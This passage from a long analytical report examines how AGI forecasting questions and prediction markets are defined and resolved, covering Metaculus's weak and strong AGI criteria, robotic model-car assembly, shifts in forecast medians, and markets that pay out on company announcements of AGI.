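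These games require less dexterity than *Montezuma's Revenge*. *NetHack* waits for the player to act, and Astra played it through a text terminal with access to guides and the game's source code. *Pokémon* rarely punishes a late button press. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is more relevant to the other half of the condition, learning quickly. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% with the standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, so a model's score can depend heavily on the software used to run it.

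*Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, is the closest comparison because the player has to move and aim. Astra completed it in about 24 hours in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze paused the game whenever the model was thinking and supplied it with screenshots and the player's position. Without these pauses, the recording lasts about two hours.

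Under the weak question's rules, the position data would be a problem because the system may use only what it sees. The pauses are harder to judge. The criteria count "the equivalent of" real-time play, which suggests that the clock should run only while the game does, but an Atari joystick has no pause button. If administrators allowed pauses, a slow model could take as long as it needed to plan each jump. Without pauses, the condition would also test how fast the model runs.

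The meaning of "learn" is also unclear. The criteria limit how long a model can play but not how much it can read about the game, and the web has maps and walkthroughs of all 24 rooms of this 40-year-old Atari title. A model that had memorised them could follow a route without discovering anything. Planned Obsolescence describes games as useful mainly for testing whether an agent improves as it plays, and uses *Slay the Spire 2* for one forecast partly because models had probably memorised more about the first game.

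Strong results on one game also don't guarantee success on the next. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour *Minecraft* test in which Astra got further than any other AI system, then turned to farming after a monster blew it up. Still, a model that can finish *Portal* has most of the skills that GPT-4o and Operator lacked. The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition now probably remains unmet as much because of lack of interest as because of difficulty.

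Some researchers still test AI on Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on these games, appeared in November. A high score on such a test would not necessarily settle the weak question, because Atari benchmarks usually measure points and the question depends on rooms visited. Somebody would have to record where the explorer went and how long the system had played.

### Edits to live questions

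The conditions have changed while people were forecasting on them. The older text of the weak question required the system to have "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", but let it train on other mathematics problems. This limit appears in a copy of the Our World in Data text republished in March 2023, but was gone from the question by 26 February 2026.

The limit was meant to make the exam test mathematics rather than memory, but it was almost impossible to check. Developers train large models on huge amounts of web text and seldom publish a full list of it. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could have shown that its score of 700 qualified. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* assumed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and predicted that nobody would remove them from a training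 run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Under the old text, a model that solved Olympiad problems could therefore still have failed the SAT condition because of the limit, and the condition might never have been verified. With the limit removed, AI had already met the condition years earlier.

Similarly, the strong question no longer requires a score of at least 75% on every MMLU subject, but Manifold's mirror market still lists that minimum. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would meet the new text and fail the old one, so traders on the mirror face two incompatible versions of the question.

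The revised wording does not explain the change, but errors in MMLU's answer key are a plausible reason. Aryo Gema of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues rechecked part of the exam in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some of those questions were unclear, and others had the wrong official answer. If the key is wrong for 30% of a subject's questions, a perfect expert scores 70% and fails the 75% minimum. The same errors would lower the average across all 57 subjects by only about half a percentage point. The old rule therefore made the whole question depend on the subject with the least accurate answer key. It also favoured models that had memorised the faulty key, since they could pass where a virologist who answered correctly could not.

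Metaculus must also have made an earlier and larger edit. The strong AGI question opened on 23 August 2020, but the APPS paper did not appear until May 2021, so Metaculus added the programming condition after forecasting had begun. The MMLU paper came out in September 2020, so the knowledge condition was probably added later too. A single line plotting the question's median from 2020 to 2026 therefore combines forecasts about different tests.

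The two recent edits probably had little effect on the median. Each relaxed an exam requirement that was no longer the main obstacle, since the weak question still required the Atari game and the strong question still required the car and the long Turing test. But a forecaster who had chosen a late date because of the virology answer key would have lost that reason as soon as the question was edited.

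### How old tests move a date

Benchmark designers call a test "saturated" when the best systems score so highly that it no longer separates them. When a question has several conditions, saturation first brings the forecast date forward, as forecasters stop worrying about one condition after another. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives the median forecast for the weak AGI question as 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and January 2026 about a year after that.

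The forecast date then moved later, although the models kept improving. The median on Metaculus was 17 October 2027 as of 30 October 2025, and 23 June 2028 as of 20 June 2026. Mollick remarked in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, even though his list showed only the Atari game left. The most likely explanation is that the forecast already reflected progress on the easy conditions. Further progress in mathematics or conversation could no longer bring the date much closer, while every month without an attempt at the game pushed it back.

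By 26 October 2026 the weak question's median on Metaculus had moved earlier again, to 3 September 2027. General excitement about AI, rather than the summer's successes in video games, must explain at least part of this change, because the strong question's median also fell by more than two years between the same two copies, from February 2033 to November 2030, and that question doesn't include a video game.

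Forecasts on a narrower question suggest how much the weak AGI question's other conditions may matter. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) requires an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes, while the weak AGI question allows 100 hours. In a November 2025 copy, its median was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the date then shown for weak AGI. The comparison is rough because the narrower question had only 62 forecasters, some of whom may not have updated for years, but it suggests that they expected some AI to master the game well before a system general enough to qualify as weak AGI did.

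Training on test material can move a date in either direction. If the criteria don't exclude it, the question may resolve early because a model memorised the answers. *Long list of AI questions* warned forecasters that OpenAI might not have kept benchmark questions out of GPT-4's training data, in which case its scores would be weak evidence of its intelligence. If the criteria forbid it, as the old SAT limit partly did, the date moves later because outsiders can't verify compliance. Metaculus's MMLU series excluded models "specifically trained" on the exam's data. That wording excludes deliberate training on the exam but not a model that came across the answers on the web. The strong AGI question has no such exclusion for MMLU, so a contaminated score would count.

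Once a test is saturated, laboratories also lose their reason to run it, so a question can resolve later than the capability arrives. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a separate question about MMLU, was still open in a copy from July 2025, with a median of 28 July 2025. Such a median can mean that forecasters think the ability has arrived, or nearly arrived, and are waiting for someone to document it. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page gave prominence to FrontierMath, on which Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, because a new high score on a difficult exam impresses customers and another point on MMLU does not.

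The missing attempt at *Montezuma's Revenge* need not be expensive. In CozyBlaze's *Portal* run, Astra made 3,336 calls to its tools, such as the software that controls the game, in about two hours of play, at a list price of $571. At the same rate, the full 100 hours would take about 167,000 calls and cost roughly $29,000, which a laboratory could easily afford. A system that learned the game quickly would need far less. CozyBlaze paid for the *Portal* run with a $200 subscription, so a hobbyist could complete the last unfinished item on the weak question's list.

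## Robotic assembly and the gap between the weak and strong questions

The last clear obstacle to the weak AGI question is an Atari game, while the hardest condition of the strong question is probably assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4. The criteria, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, require "general robotic capabilities" of the type that would let a system assemble the car satisfactorily and autonomously from human-readable instructions. The system may use any "appropriate actuators", such as a robot's motors, arms and grippers. The weak question has no physical condition, so the model car is the obvious explanation for the years between the two forecast dates.

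### What the kit demands

The criteria specify the kit as sold around 2021, although Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in a database for model builders, dates it to 2014. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* lists about 450 parts, mostly metal and plastic, for a car 55 cm long. The instructions have 112 stages. Three of the booklets cover 25 stages in 180 numbered steps, so at that rate the whole build would have about 800 steps.

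Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari* lists 16 types of screw, which the builder first has to tell apart. The smallest is 1.7 mm thick and 3 mm long. Types J and N have the same diameter, length, head and colour. They differ only in their thread, because one cuts its own groove in plastic and the other fits a threaded hole in metal. By stage 105, Agora Models also calls for types R, S and T, which are not among the 16.

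Other parts are flexible or delicate. The engine has twelve spark plug leads, thin cables that have to run in front of the intake trumpets and under a flange. The builder widens one end of each lead with a cocktail stick, going no deeper than 2 mm, and uses tweezers to fit the leads to the engine. The mesh on the trumpets bends if pressed, but joining the two halves of the engine takes some force. Some parts fit so tightly that the builder may have to file a hole wider.

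Some mistakes in building the model are hard to undo. In the first stage of Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the builder soaks sponsors' logos in warm water, slides them onto the spoiler and leaves them to dry for several hours. The builder then scrapes chrome off the joints, because the glue will not stick to it. Later, the builder tightens a wheel screw fully and then loosens it by half a turn so that the wheel can spin. In stage 106, near the end, the builder removes the shock absorbers from the almost complete car and refits them around a new support.

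Even a low error rate is a problem in such a long sequence. A robot that fits each of the 450 parts correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would build a perfect car in about 1% of attempts. With 99.9% accuracy, it would succeed in 64%.

Recovering from errors can make up for poor accuracy. A robot that succeeded only 78% of the time on each part would still complete about 80% of its cars, provided that it noticed every failure and could try each part up to five times without breaking anything. The instructions also rely on this ability. Stage 7 ends by telling the builder to compare the result with a photograph and correct the assembly if necessary.

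### What the wording leaves open

"Satisfactorily" could mean that the car must match the photographs exactly, or it could allow minor faults such as a crooked logo and a leftover screw. The last ten stages cover an alternative rear wing, rain tyres and display stands, so a robot could arguably meet the condition by stopping at stage 102. The condition sets no limit on time or cost.

The robot may also build "the equivalent of" the car. This allowance is practical because Agora Models describes its version as a limited edition of 60, but the criteria do not define equivalence. A different metal car with several hundred parts would surely qualify. A flat-pack wardrobe comes with screws and a manual but has far fewer small parts. A factory machine can put hundreds of tiny components on a circuit board, but engineers program it for that product instead of giving it instructions written for people.

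The criteria also accept "a sufficiently similar demonstration", which loosens the condition again. An administrator could use that phrase to accept a robot that built only the engine and suspension. A build in a simulator seems less likely to qualify, since the mention of actuators implies a real robot.

Because a single demonstration is enough, a robot could fail dozens of times and still qualify. The robot with 99% accuracy in the example above would need about 90 attempts on average, which a patient laboratory could make. However, the condition requires *general* robotic capabilities. A robot that had rehearsed this one kit thousands of times might be unable to build anything else, but the text contains no rule against rehearsal.

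The administrators might also have to decide whether an entry meets the requirement for a single, unified system. A developer could, for example, connect a language model, which reads the instructions and talks to the judges, to a separately trained program that moves the arms.

### How close robots have come

The closest robot demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 involve much smaller tasks than assembling the Ferrari model. In *FurnitureVLA* (2026), a real two-armed robot attempted a seven-step assembly of an IVAR chair and completed it in 40% of runs. Magnets joined the parts, so the robot did not have to handle screws. It corrected some of its own mistakes. For example, when it had a poor grip on the seat panel, it opened the gripper, moved and tried again.

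The chair robot's success rate on individual steps averaged 78%, the figure used in the second example above. If the failures had been independent, the robot would have finished only about 17% of chairs, so the failures probably clustered in the same runs. Its first-attempt accuracy would be good enough for the Ferrari if it could keep that accuracy on 3 mm screws and reliably repair its mistakes, but it hasn't done either.

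Robots have managed longer sequences with toy bricks. In *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026), a person placed the first brick, and a two-armed robot planned and built the rest. It completed the two shorter designs in nine of ten attempts. For the three harder designs, people supplied corrections for the skills that had failed, and the robot then finished 11 of 15 attempts. Its completion rate on these designs was above 95%, so even the failed attempts must have been mostly complete.

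*Fabrica* (2025) tested a two-armed robot on seven objects, including a car, a gamepad and a stool, and reported success rates with up to two human interventions. Under the Metaculus wording, only runs without intervention would count as autonomous. Small parts slipped in the gripper, and errors accumulated in large assemblies until the final parts were out of position. Both problems would be worse with the Ferrari model.

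Screws add to the difficulty. The robot in *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair* (2026) built objects from wooden blocks with 25 mm screws, almost twice as long as the longest of the Ferrari kit's 16 types. Some of the wood split and the screwdriving was inconsistent, so the objects deviated modestly from their designs. The software had also reshaped blocks before assembly, usually making them thinner, so that the screws would reach through both blocks being joined. A robot building the Ferrari would have to use the parts as supplied.

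*AlphaNIST*, a project from October 2026, comes closer to the kit's scale. Its simulated robot learned by trial and error to assemble components on a standard test board, which has parts as small as 4 mm and nuts that jam if they tilt. It has completed sequences of ten parts. This skill may not carry over to a real robot, since *Fabrica* found a noticeable gap between simulated and real performance.

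All these robots are specialists, but the strong question requires a single system that can do every task, so the assembly skills of general-purpose models matter more. *AssemblyWorld* (2026) tests such models on assembling digital objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59.4% of tasks overall. Its success rate was 90% when rejoining objects broken in two, but only 40% when assembling multi-part furniture from an image.

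*JARVIS* (2026) gave general-purpose models visual manuals for brick structures. Scores on simple structures fell sharply when the models had to add three to five bricks instead of one or two. Better software for carrying out the moves helped, but on hard tasks it raised the score only from 4.49 to 8.35, because the models lost track of what they had already built. Models can also have trouble reading the manual. When *Manual2Skill++* (2025) blanked out the picture for one step of each build, the better of two models identified the parts and connections perfectly in at most 64% of steps.

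### The two medians and the gap

The gap between the community medians was once far larger. According to figures in The Decoder, it was nearly 15 years when the strong median was mid-2057. About a year later, the strong median had moved to October 2031 and the gap was under six years. On 31 October 2022, the gap was about 12 years, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

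| Date of copy | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Gap in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 | Hadshar |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 | 5.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | 4.3 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 | Metaculus |
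| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 | Metaculus |

The strong question's median moved by about a month within a week in March, so small differences between the rows mean little. Longterm Wiki's copy from 15 March shows a median of September 2032, which gives a gap of about 4.4 years.

The October figures may be older than their date. A copy from July 2026 has the same medians and quartiles to the day, which is unlikely if the forecasts were still being updated. The weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so a forecast made in late October would have put a 25% chance on dates that had already passed without a resolution. It is safer to date the 3.2-year figure to some time between July and October.

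By 6 December 2026, the strong median on Metaculus had moved to 15 April 2030. The most recent weak median available for comparison is 3 September 2027. If the weak median had not changed by December, the gap would be 2.6 years, but this is only a rough guide because the weak forecast has moved before.

Comparing strong and weak medians from different months can be badly misleading. On 22 February 2025 the strong median on Metaculus was 4 April 2030, only 11 days earlier than in December 2026, although it had moved to 2033 in between. Comparing that February date with the weak Metaculus median of 2 May 2027, recorded on 18 July 2025, gives a gap of 2.9 years. The matched copies from October 2025 give a gap almost twice as large. The strong median moved by more than three years between February and October 2025, while the weak median was still 19 April 2027 in a Metaculus copy from 31 August.

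The gap also varies across the forecast distributions. In the October 2026 copy, the lower quartiles were 1.5 years apart, the medians 3.2 years and the upper quartiles almost seven. Forecasters gave a substantial chance to a long delay between the weak and strong questions resolving, which the medians alone do not show.

### How much of the gap robotics can explain

The strong question's exams should account for little of the gap, since AI has passed one and could probably pass the other. Only the weak question includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, which narrows the gap. The main reasons for the strong question's later date are therefore the longer Turing test and the robotic car assembly.

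Barnett's question on the long adversarial Turing test gives a rough way to separate the effect of robotics from that of the harder conversation test. Its median in mid-October 2025 was 10 May 2029, about 1.6 years after the weak question's median from the same month. The strong question's median was another 4.1 years later. By this estimate, the harder conversation test accounts for a little over a quarter of the 5.7-year gap, and robotics could account for up to about 70%.

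The true share is probably lower. Barnett's test is not identical to the strong question's, and different people forecast on each question. The 4.1 years also include any delay from requiring one system to have every ability, and the median date for meeting several conditions together can be later than the median for any one of them. Still, the October 2025 gap would be hard to explain without a substantial delay for robotics.

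A question in a 2022 tournament comes close to measuring that delay. Hadshar describes it as a version of the strong question that kept the two-hour Turing test, the knowledge exam and the programming test but replaced the car assembly with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Both dates were later than Metaculus's median at the time for the strong question with the car assembly, which was 2040. If the car assembly were the main obstacle, the version without it should have had an earlier date.

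The comparison shows that a change of forecasters can move the date by more than today's entire gap between the weak and strong questions. Robotics may still have mattered, because the groups differed in more than the question they answered. A cleaner test would be to ask the same people for two dates, one under the present criteria and one under the same criteria without the car assembly.

The gap has not closely followed progress in robotics recently. Between the June and October copies, the strong median moved about 27 months earlier and the weak median moved less than ten. The chair robot appeared in July, but a 40% success rate with magnetic joints hardly justifies moving the date for a 450-part kit more than two years earlier. Forecasters may instead expect better general-purpose AI to speed up robotics research, which would bring the two dates closer together even without an impressive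 robot demonstration. None of the main factors listed on the strong question's page in December 2026 concerned robots.

### Whether AGI needs a body

The best argument for requiring physical work is that an AI system without robots depends on people to build any factory it designs. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* describes how capable humanoid robots could help assemble more robots, speed up factory construction and generate the data needed to improve the robots. On this view, a test that leaves out physical work doesn't show when AI could begin to expand its own workforce.

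A physical task is also harder to pass by memorisation. Memorising the Ferrari instructions would not help a model detect that a screw had gone in crooked. Human intelligence includes this kind of practical skill, so a system that lacks it is not "general" in the ordinary sense of the word.

The opposing argument is that AI could transform the economy without physical skills, because software development, accounting, much of scientific research and the design of better AI consist largely of work on computers. If robotic assembly came three years after AI could do these jobs well, the strong question would remain open throughout the period when office workers most needed a warning.

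Some forecasting projects leave out physical work for this reason or avoid the term AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of them. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder" that could take over programming at an AI company. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, defines AGI by non-physical tasks only. To qualify, a system must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of those tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

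A question without a robotics requirement is not necessarily easier to satisfy. LEAP's question has no such requirement, but its median in an April and May 2026 survey was 2050, about 17 years later than the strong question's median that June. LEAP's panel differs from the Metaculus crowd, but its question also sets a much more demanding standard, because it covers most non-physical work and limits the cost.

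The requirement to assemble a model car makes the strong question's date less useful to readers who want to know when AI will change office work. It makes more sense for readers who care about factories, construction or AI that can operate without human labour, but they would need a harder physical test. Epoch AI expects robots to contribute much to building more robots only after many capable ones are in use. A useful milestone for that stage would measure cost, speed and reliability across unfamiliar jobs, but one robot could satisfy the Metaculus condition by building one model car, however long it took.

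## Questions settled by a company's announcement

Several prediction markets pay out if a company announces AGI, whether or not its system has passed any test. Their resolvers read press releases and news reports instead of evaluating the system. This makes the markets easier to settle than Metaculus questions that list tasks for an AI to complete, such as building a model car. However, the markets' prices depend on what executives choose to say as well as on what AI can do.

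### Whose words count

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI has the most detailed rules. In the copy that Solflare showed on 8 June 2026, the announcement must come after the market opened, so a company that had already declared AGI would have to declare it again. A private company qualifies only if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered it. This requirement excludes a shell company created to win the bet, but not a small start-up seeking publicity.

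Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is much shorter. Solflare's copy from 3 April 2026 requires OpenAI to announce that "they have attained AGI" and names OpenAI as the only source. It doesn't specify who can speak for the company, or whether a remark to journalists is an announcement.

Polymarket's contract accepts an announcement by "an official representative" of OpenAI. The evidence is mainly official information, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives it a C for clarity because the contract has several sources and no rule for choosing between them if they conflict. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* reproduce the same wording from Polymarket contracts with earlier deadlines. Struct's copy lists "Yes" shares in the 2025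 contract for sale at a tenth of a cent.

Two Manifold markets set a lower bar. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* needed only a claim by a top executive, such as chief executive Sam Altman or president Greg Brockman. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* also accepted executives' statements. Its criteria include a definition of AGI, but the result depends only on what OpenAI says.

| Question | Who must say it | What they must say | Where | Deadline |
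|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | A public company or an established private one | That it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI | The company, US securities filings or 19 news organisations | End of 2028, 2029 or 2030 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | OpenAI | End of 2026, 2027 or 2029 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created an AGI | Official information or a consensus of credible reporting | End of 2026 |
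| Manifold, 2025 claim | OpenAI or a top executive | That it has achieved AGI | Not specified | End of 2025 |
| Manifold, GPT-5 | OpenAI, including key executives | That GPT-5 has achieved AGI | Press releases, blog posts or statements | On release |
| Metaculus, GPT-5 | OpenAI | That GPT-5 is AGI | Not specified in the title | 30 days after release |

The Metaculus question in the last row had 121 forecasters and resolved No, according to a Metaculus copy from 26 October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the company had until early September to make the claim. The result is a poor guide to GPT-5's capabilities, because OpenAI could have made the question resolve Yes with a one-sentence statement.

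Contracts that depend on a company's announcement imply earlier dates than the strong AGI question. On 8 June 2026, Solflare listed Kalshi's contracts on any company announcing AGI at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices put the median before 2029, at least four years earlier than the strong question's median later that month.

The same prices imply that the chance of a first announcement falls over time. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the chance of an announcement that year is 19% (7 in 36). If there is still none by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is 7% (2 in 29). Traders forecasting capability alone would presumably expect the chance to rise as AI improved. A falling chance makes more sense if they think years without an announcement would show that companies had decided to avoid the term. Thin trading or traders' reluctance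 to tie up money until 2031 could also explain it.

### Executives' claims and the rules

Executives have come close to declaring AGI several times since the start of 2025. That January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. This would not have counted on any of the markets, because he did not claim that OpenAI had built it. At the launch of GPT-5, he called the model generally intelligent but said it still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after release. That remark fell within Metaculus's 30-day window, but "No" is the right answer because of the qualification.

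Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further on an earnings call in late August 2026. He said that for many tasks "we" could say that we had achieved AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The word "achieved" matches Kalshi's any-company rule, and an earnings call is a formal setting. But Huang limited the claim to certain tasks, and "we" could mean the whole industry. The rule requires an explicit statement that *the company* has achieved AGI, so his remark would not qualify under a strict reading.

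In an interview published the same day, Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. A prediction doesn't satisfy any of the contracts, even if it comes from OpenAI's CEO.

The hardest case is Brockman's press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

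Brockman is clearly an official representative, so he meets Polymarket's first requirement. But saying that the world is in an AGI era is not quite the same as saying that OpenAI has created an AGI, and he had just passed up an invitation to say so. Kalshi's any-company rule would exclude the remark for the same reason, since it requires an explicit statement. Although Kalshi's OpenAI contract is vaguer, "attained" still describes an achievement by the company. The remark would have been most likely to count under Manifold's 2025 wording, which required only a claim, but that market's deadline had passed eight months earlier.

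Press reports could support either side of a dispute over Polymarket's contract. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman said Astra qualified as AGI. If that is a fair account of his words, they would seem to meet the contract's terms. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that executives said the launch could mark the arrival of AGI, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered it likely. The three reports describe different degrees of certainty and so don't form a consensus, which makes "No" the better reading, though UMA's voters could reasonably disagree.

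In November 2026, a clip of Altman spread online as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026). An interviewer at a Semafor conference had asked him whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He replied that, as with AGI, it was hard to draw a clear line between not having it and suddenly having it. In the full answer, he also said that OpenAI's AI was "absolutely not" designing its successors without human supervision. The clip shouldn't count under any of the rules, but a trader who saw only the clip might have bought "Yes" shares.

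### Developers' statements in the Metaculus questions

The weak and strong AGI questions can also resolve on a company's word, because both accept a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. The developers have to claim that one system could do every task on the question's list, whether or not they call it AGI, so saying only "We have built AGI" would not be enough.

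None of the remarks by Altman, Huang and Brockman covered these tasks, so none could have resolved either question, even if everyone had believed them. This protects the Metaculus questions from marketing, but developers' statements may never be used to resolve them, because a company has no commercial reason to mention an old Atari game when it launches a product.

The word "credible" leaves the administrators to decide how much to trust a company that benefits from being believed. Astra's success at *Portal* would support a claim by OpenAI that it could finish *Montezuma's Revenge*. But if OpenAI said that Astra could build the Ferrari, the administrators would have good reason to ask for a video, since robots in published research still struggle with much simpler assemblies.

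Resolution by company announcement could matter most for the two-hour Turing test, which has no organiser. A laboratory could test a model in private and report the result without releasing the conversations. If administrators accepted the report, the strong AGI question could resolve earlier than if it required a public test.

### Reasons to announce or stay silent

Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI could have affected OpenAI's business with Microsoft. According to iClarified (2026), earlier versions of their agreement tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which an independent panel would have determined. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed.

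OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms two months later. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two announcements on his blog, reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman's statement at the Astra briefing that the term no longer had a contractual trigger supports this reading.

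This change removed a reason for OpenAI to be careful with the term "AGI", but it also removed the main reason to make a formal declaration. Prices moved little, though comparing two platforms is a crude test. Kalshi's contract for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 was at 15% on 3 April, and Polymarket's was at 14% on 14 May. Some traders may also have misunderstood the new terms. Commentary on Polymarket's page in May mentioned that the AGI clauses had gone, but still cited the independent panel as a high bar for an announcement. The contract's rules depend on OpenAI's announcement and don't require anyone to verify it, so even the old panel would not have mattered under them.

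Publicity is now the strongest reason for a company to announce AGI. 新智元 argued in August that Altman had to claim AGI before OpenAI's planned stock market listing in 2027, because a profitable rival with twice OpenAI's valuation would go public first. Siegler considers AGI a marketing term by now and sees an obvious advantage in using it, but warns that grand declarations will feed the public backlash against AI.

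When Astra launched, saying "AGI" did not trigger a new approval process in the US or Europe, because the US government's review of new models was voluntary and Europe had no check before release, as Constantin pointed out. Companies may still avoid the claim because it could give politicians an argument for stricter laws. A company preparing to sell shares also has to consider whether investors could later call an unqualified claim misleading.

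These incentives favour statements like Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", which drew the headlines that a formal declaration would have drawn without committing OpenAI to a factual claim. This creates resolution risk for traders, because companies have good reason to make statements that fall just short of the criteria.

The people who write these announcements know about them in advance. An employee who learned of a coming declaration when Polymarket's price was 12 cents could buy about 8,300 shares for $1,000 and collect about $8,300, if the purchase did not move the price. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Kalshi's any-company contract bans anyone with material non-public information from trading. It also bans employees of its listed sources. That list includes "company", so the ban seems to cover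 everyone who works for the announcing company.

### When the announcement and the capability come apart

A trader can estimate separately how likely OpenAI is to have AGI by the deadline and how likely it is to announce that it does. Suppose the trader thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will have a system the trader would call AGI. They put the chance of an announcement at 60% if it has one and 20% if it doesn't. The contract is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36 cents. If the trader decides that OpenAI is more eager for publicity than they had assumed and raises the 20% to 40%, the value rises to 48 cents, although their view of the technology hasn't changed.

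With a small change to his words, Brockman could have announced AGI early. If he had told the briefing on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI had achieved AGI with Astra, the Polymarket contract and both Kalshi contracts should have paid out, even though the model would have been the same. Specialists would have objected, as they did in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) to his vaguer remark, but their objections would not have affected the contracts.

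OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contracts don't require Astra to meet that definition either. The strong AGI question would have stayed open, and its median forecast date in early December was more than three and a half years after the imagined announcement.

The opposite can happen if the company is cautious about calling its system AGI. Suppose that in March 2029 OpenAI releases a system that passes a two-hour Turing test, builds the model Ferrari and passes both exams in public, but its lawyers prefer to call the system "our most capable model" and nobody at the company says that it is AGI. The strong question resolves that month. Kalshi's OpenAI contract expires at the end of the year and pays nothing to "Yes" holders, even though they were right about the technology.

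OpenAI might still declare AGI years later, perhaps in an anniversary post that names the 2029 model as the first AGI. Brockman has suggested that future observers might look back on Astra this way. Such a post would come too late for the 2029 contract, and any later contract would use the date of the post, not the date of the model. If the company stopped using the term, it would never make an announcement.

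## Definitions based on work and economic effects

Some question writers define AGI by the work it can do or by its effect on the economy, because a system could satisfy every item on a checklist and still be of little use in an office, and a company can announce AGI whenever it likes. These questions are closer to what most readers want to know, but they are harder to judge. Some can't resolve until employers have adopted the technology, which could be years after it first works.

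### The drop-in remote worker

Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* relies on the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", popularised by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* quotes Aschenbrenner's description of an agent that joins a company like a new hire, uses the company's software and can spend weeks completing a project alone. The Manifold question leaves out physical work, so it has no task equivalent to the model car.

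The question's creator wanted to avoid a "Yes" on a technicality and has been working out the definition with traders, who raise problems in the comments while the creator revises a list of answers in the description. The description warns people not to trade until the definition is settled. By 30 October 2025, 40 people had traded anyway, and the market displayed the year 2035.

The biggest revision was to the role of the Turing test. In an earlier version on Manifold, passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary but not sufficient. When a trader objected that this would rule out honest systems, the creator suggested asking the human participants to play machine versions of themselves, which would make "Are you human?" a useless question. The trader doubted that anyone would run such a test, and by October 2025 the creator had changed the criteria so that passing was neither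 necessary nor sufficient.

The creator's working definition is that anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a person. Employers could still prefer people at the extremes, such as a rare star on a very high salary or a barely literate worker on a very low one. An AI that is slower than a person but much cheaper could meet the definition if hiring it commonly made business sense, but one that is both slower and more expensive would not.

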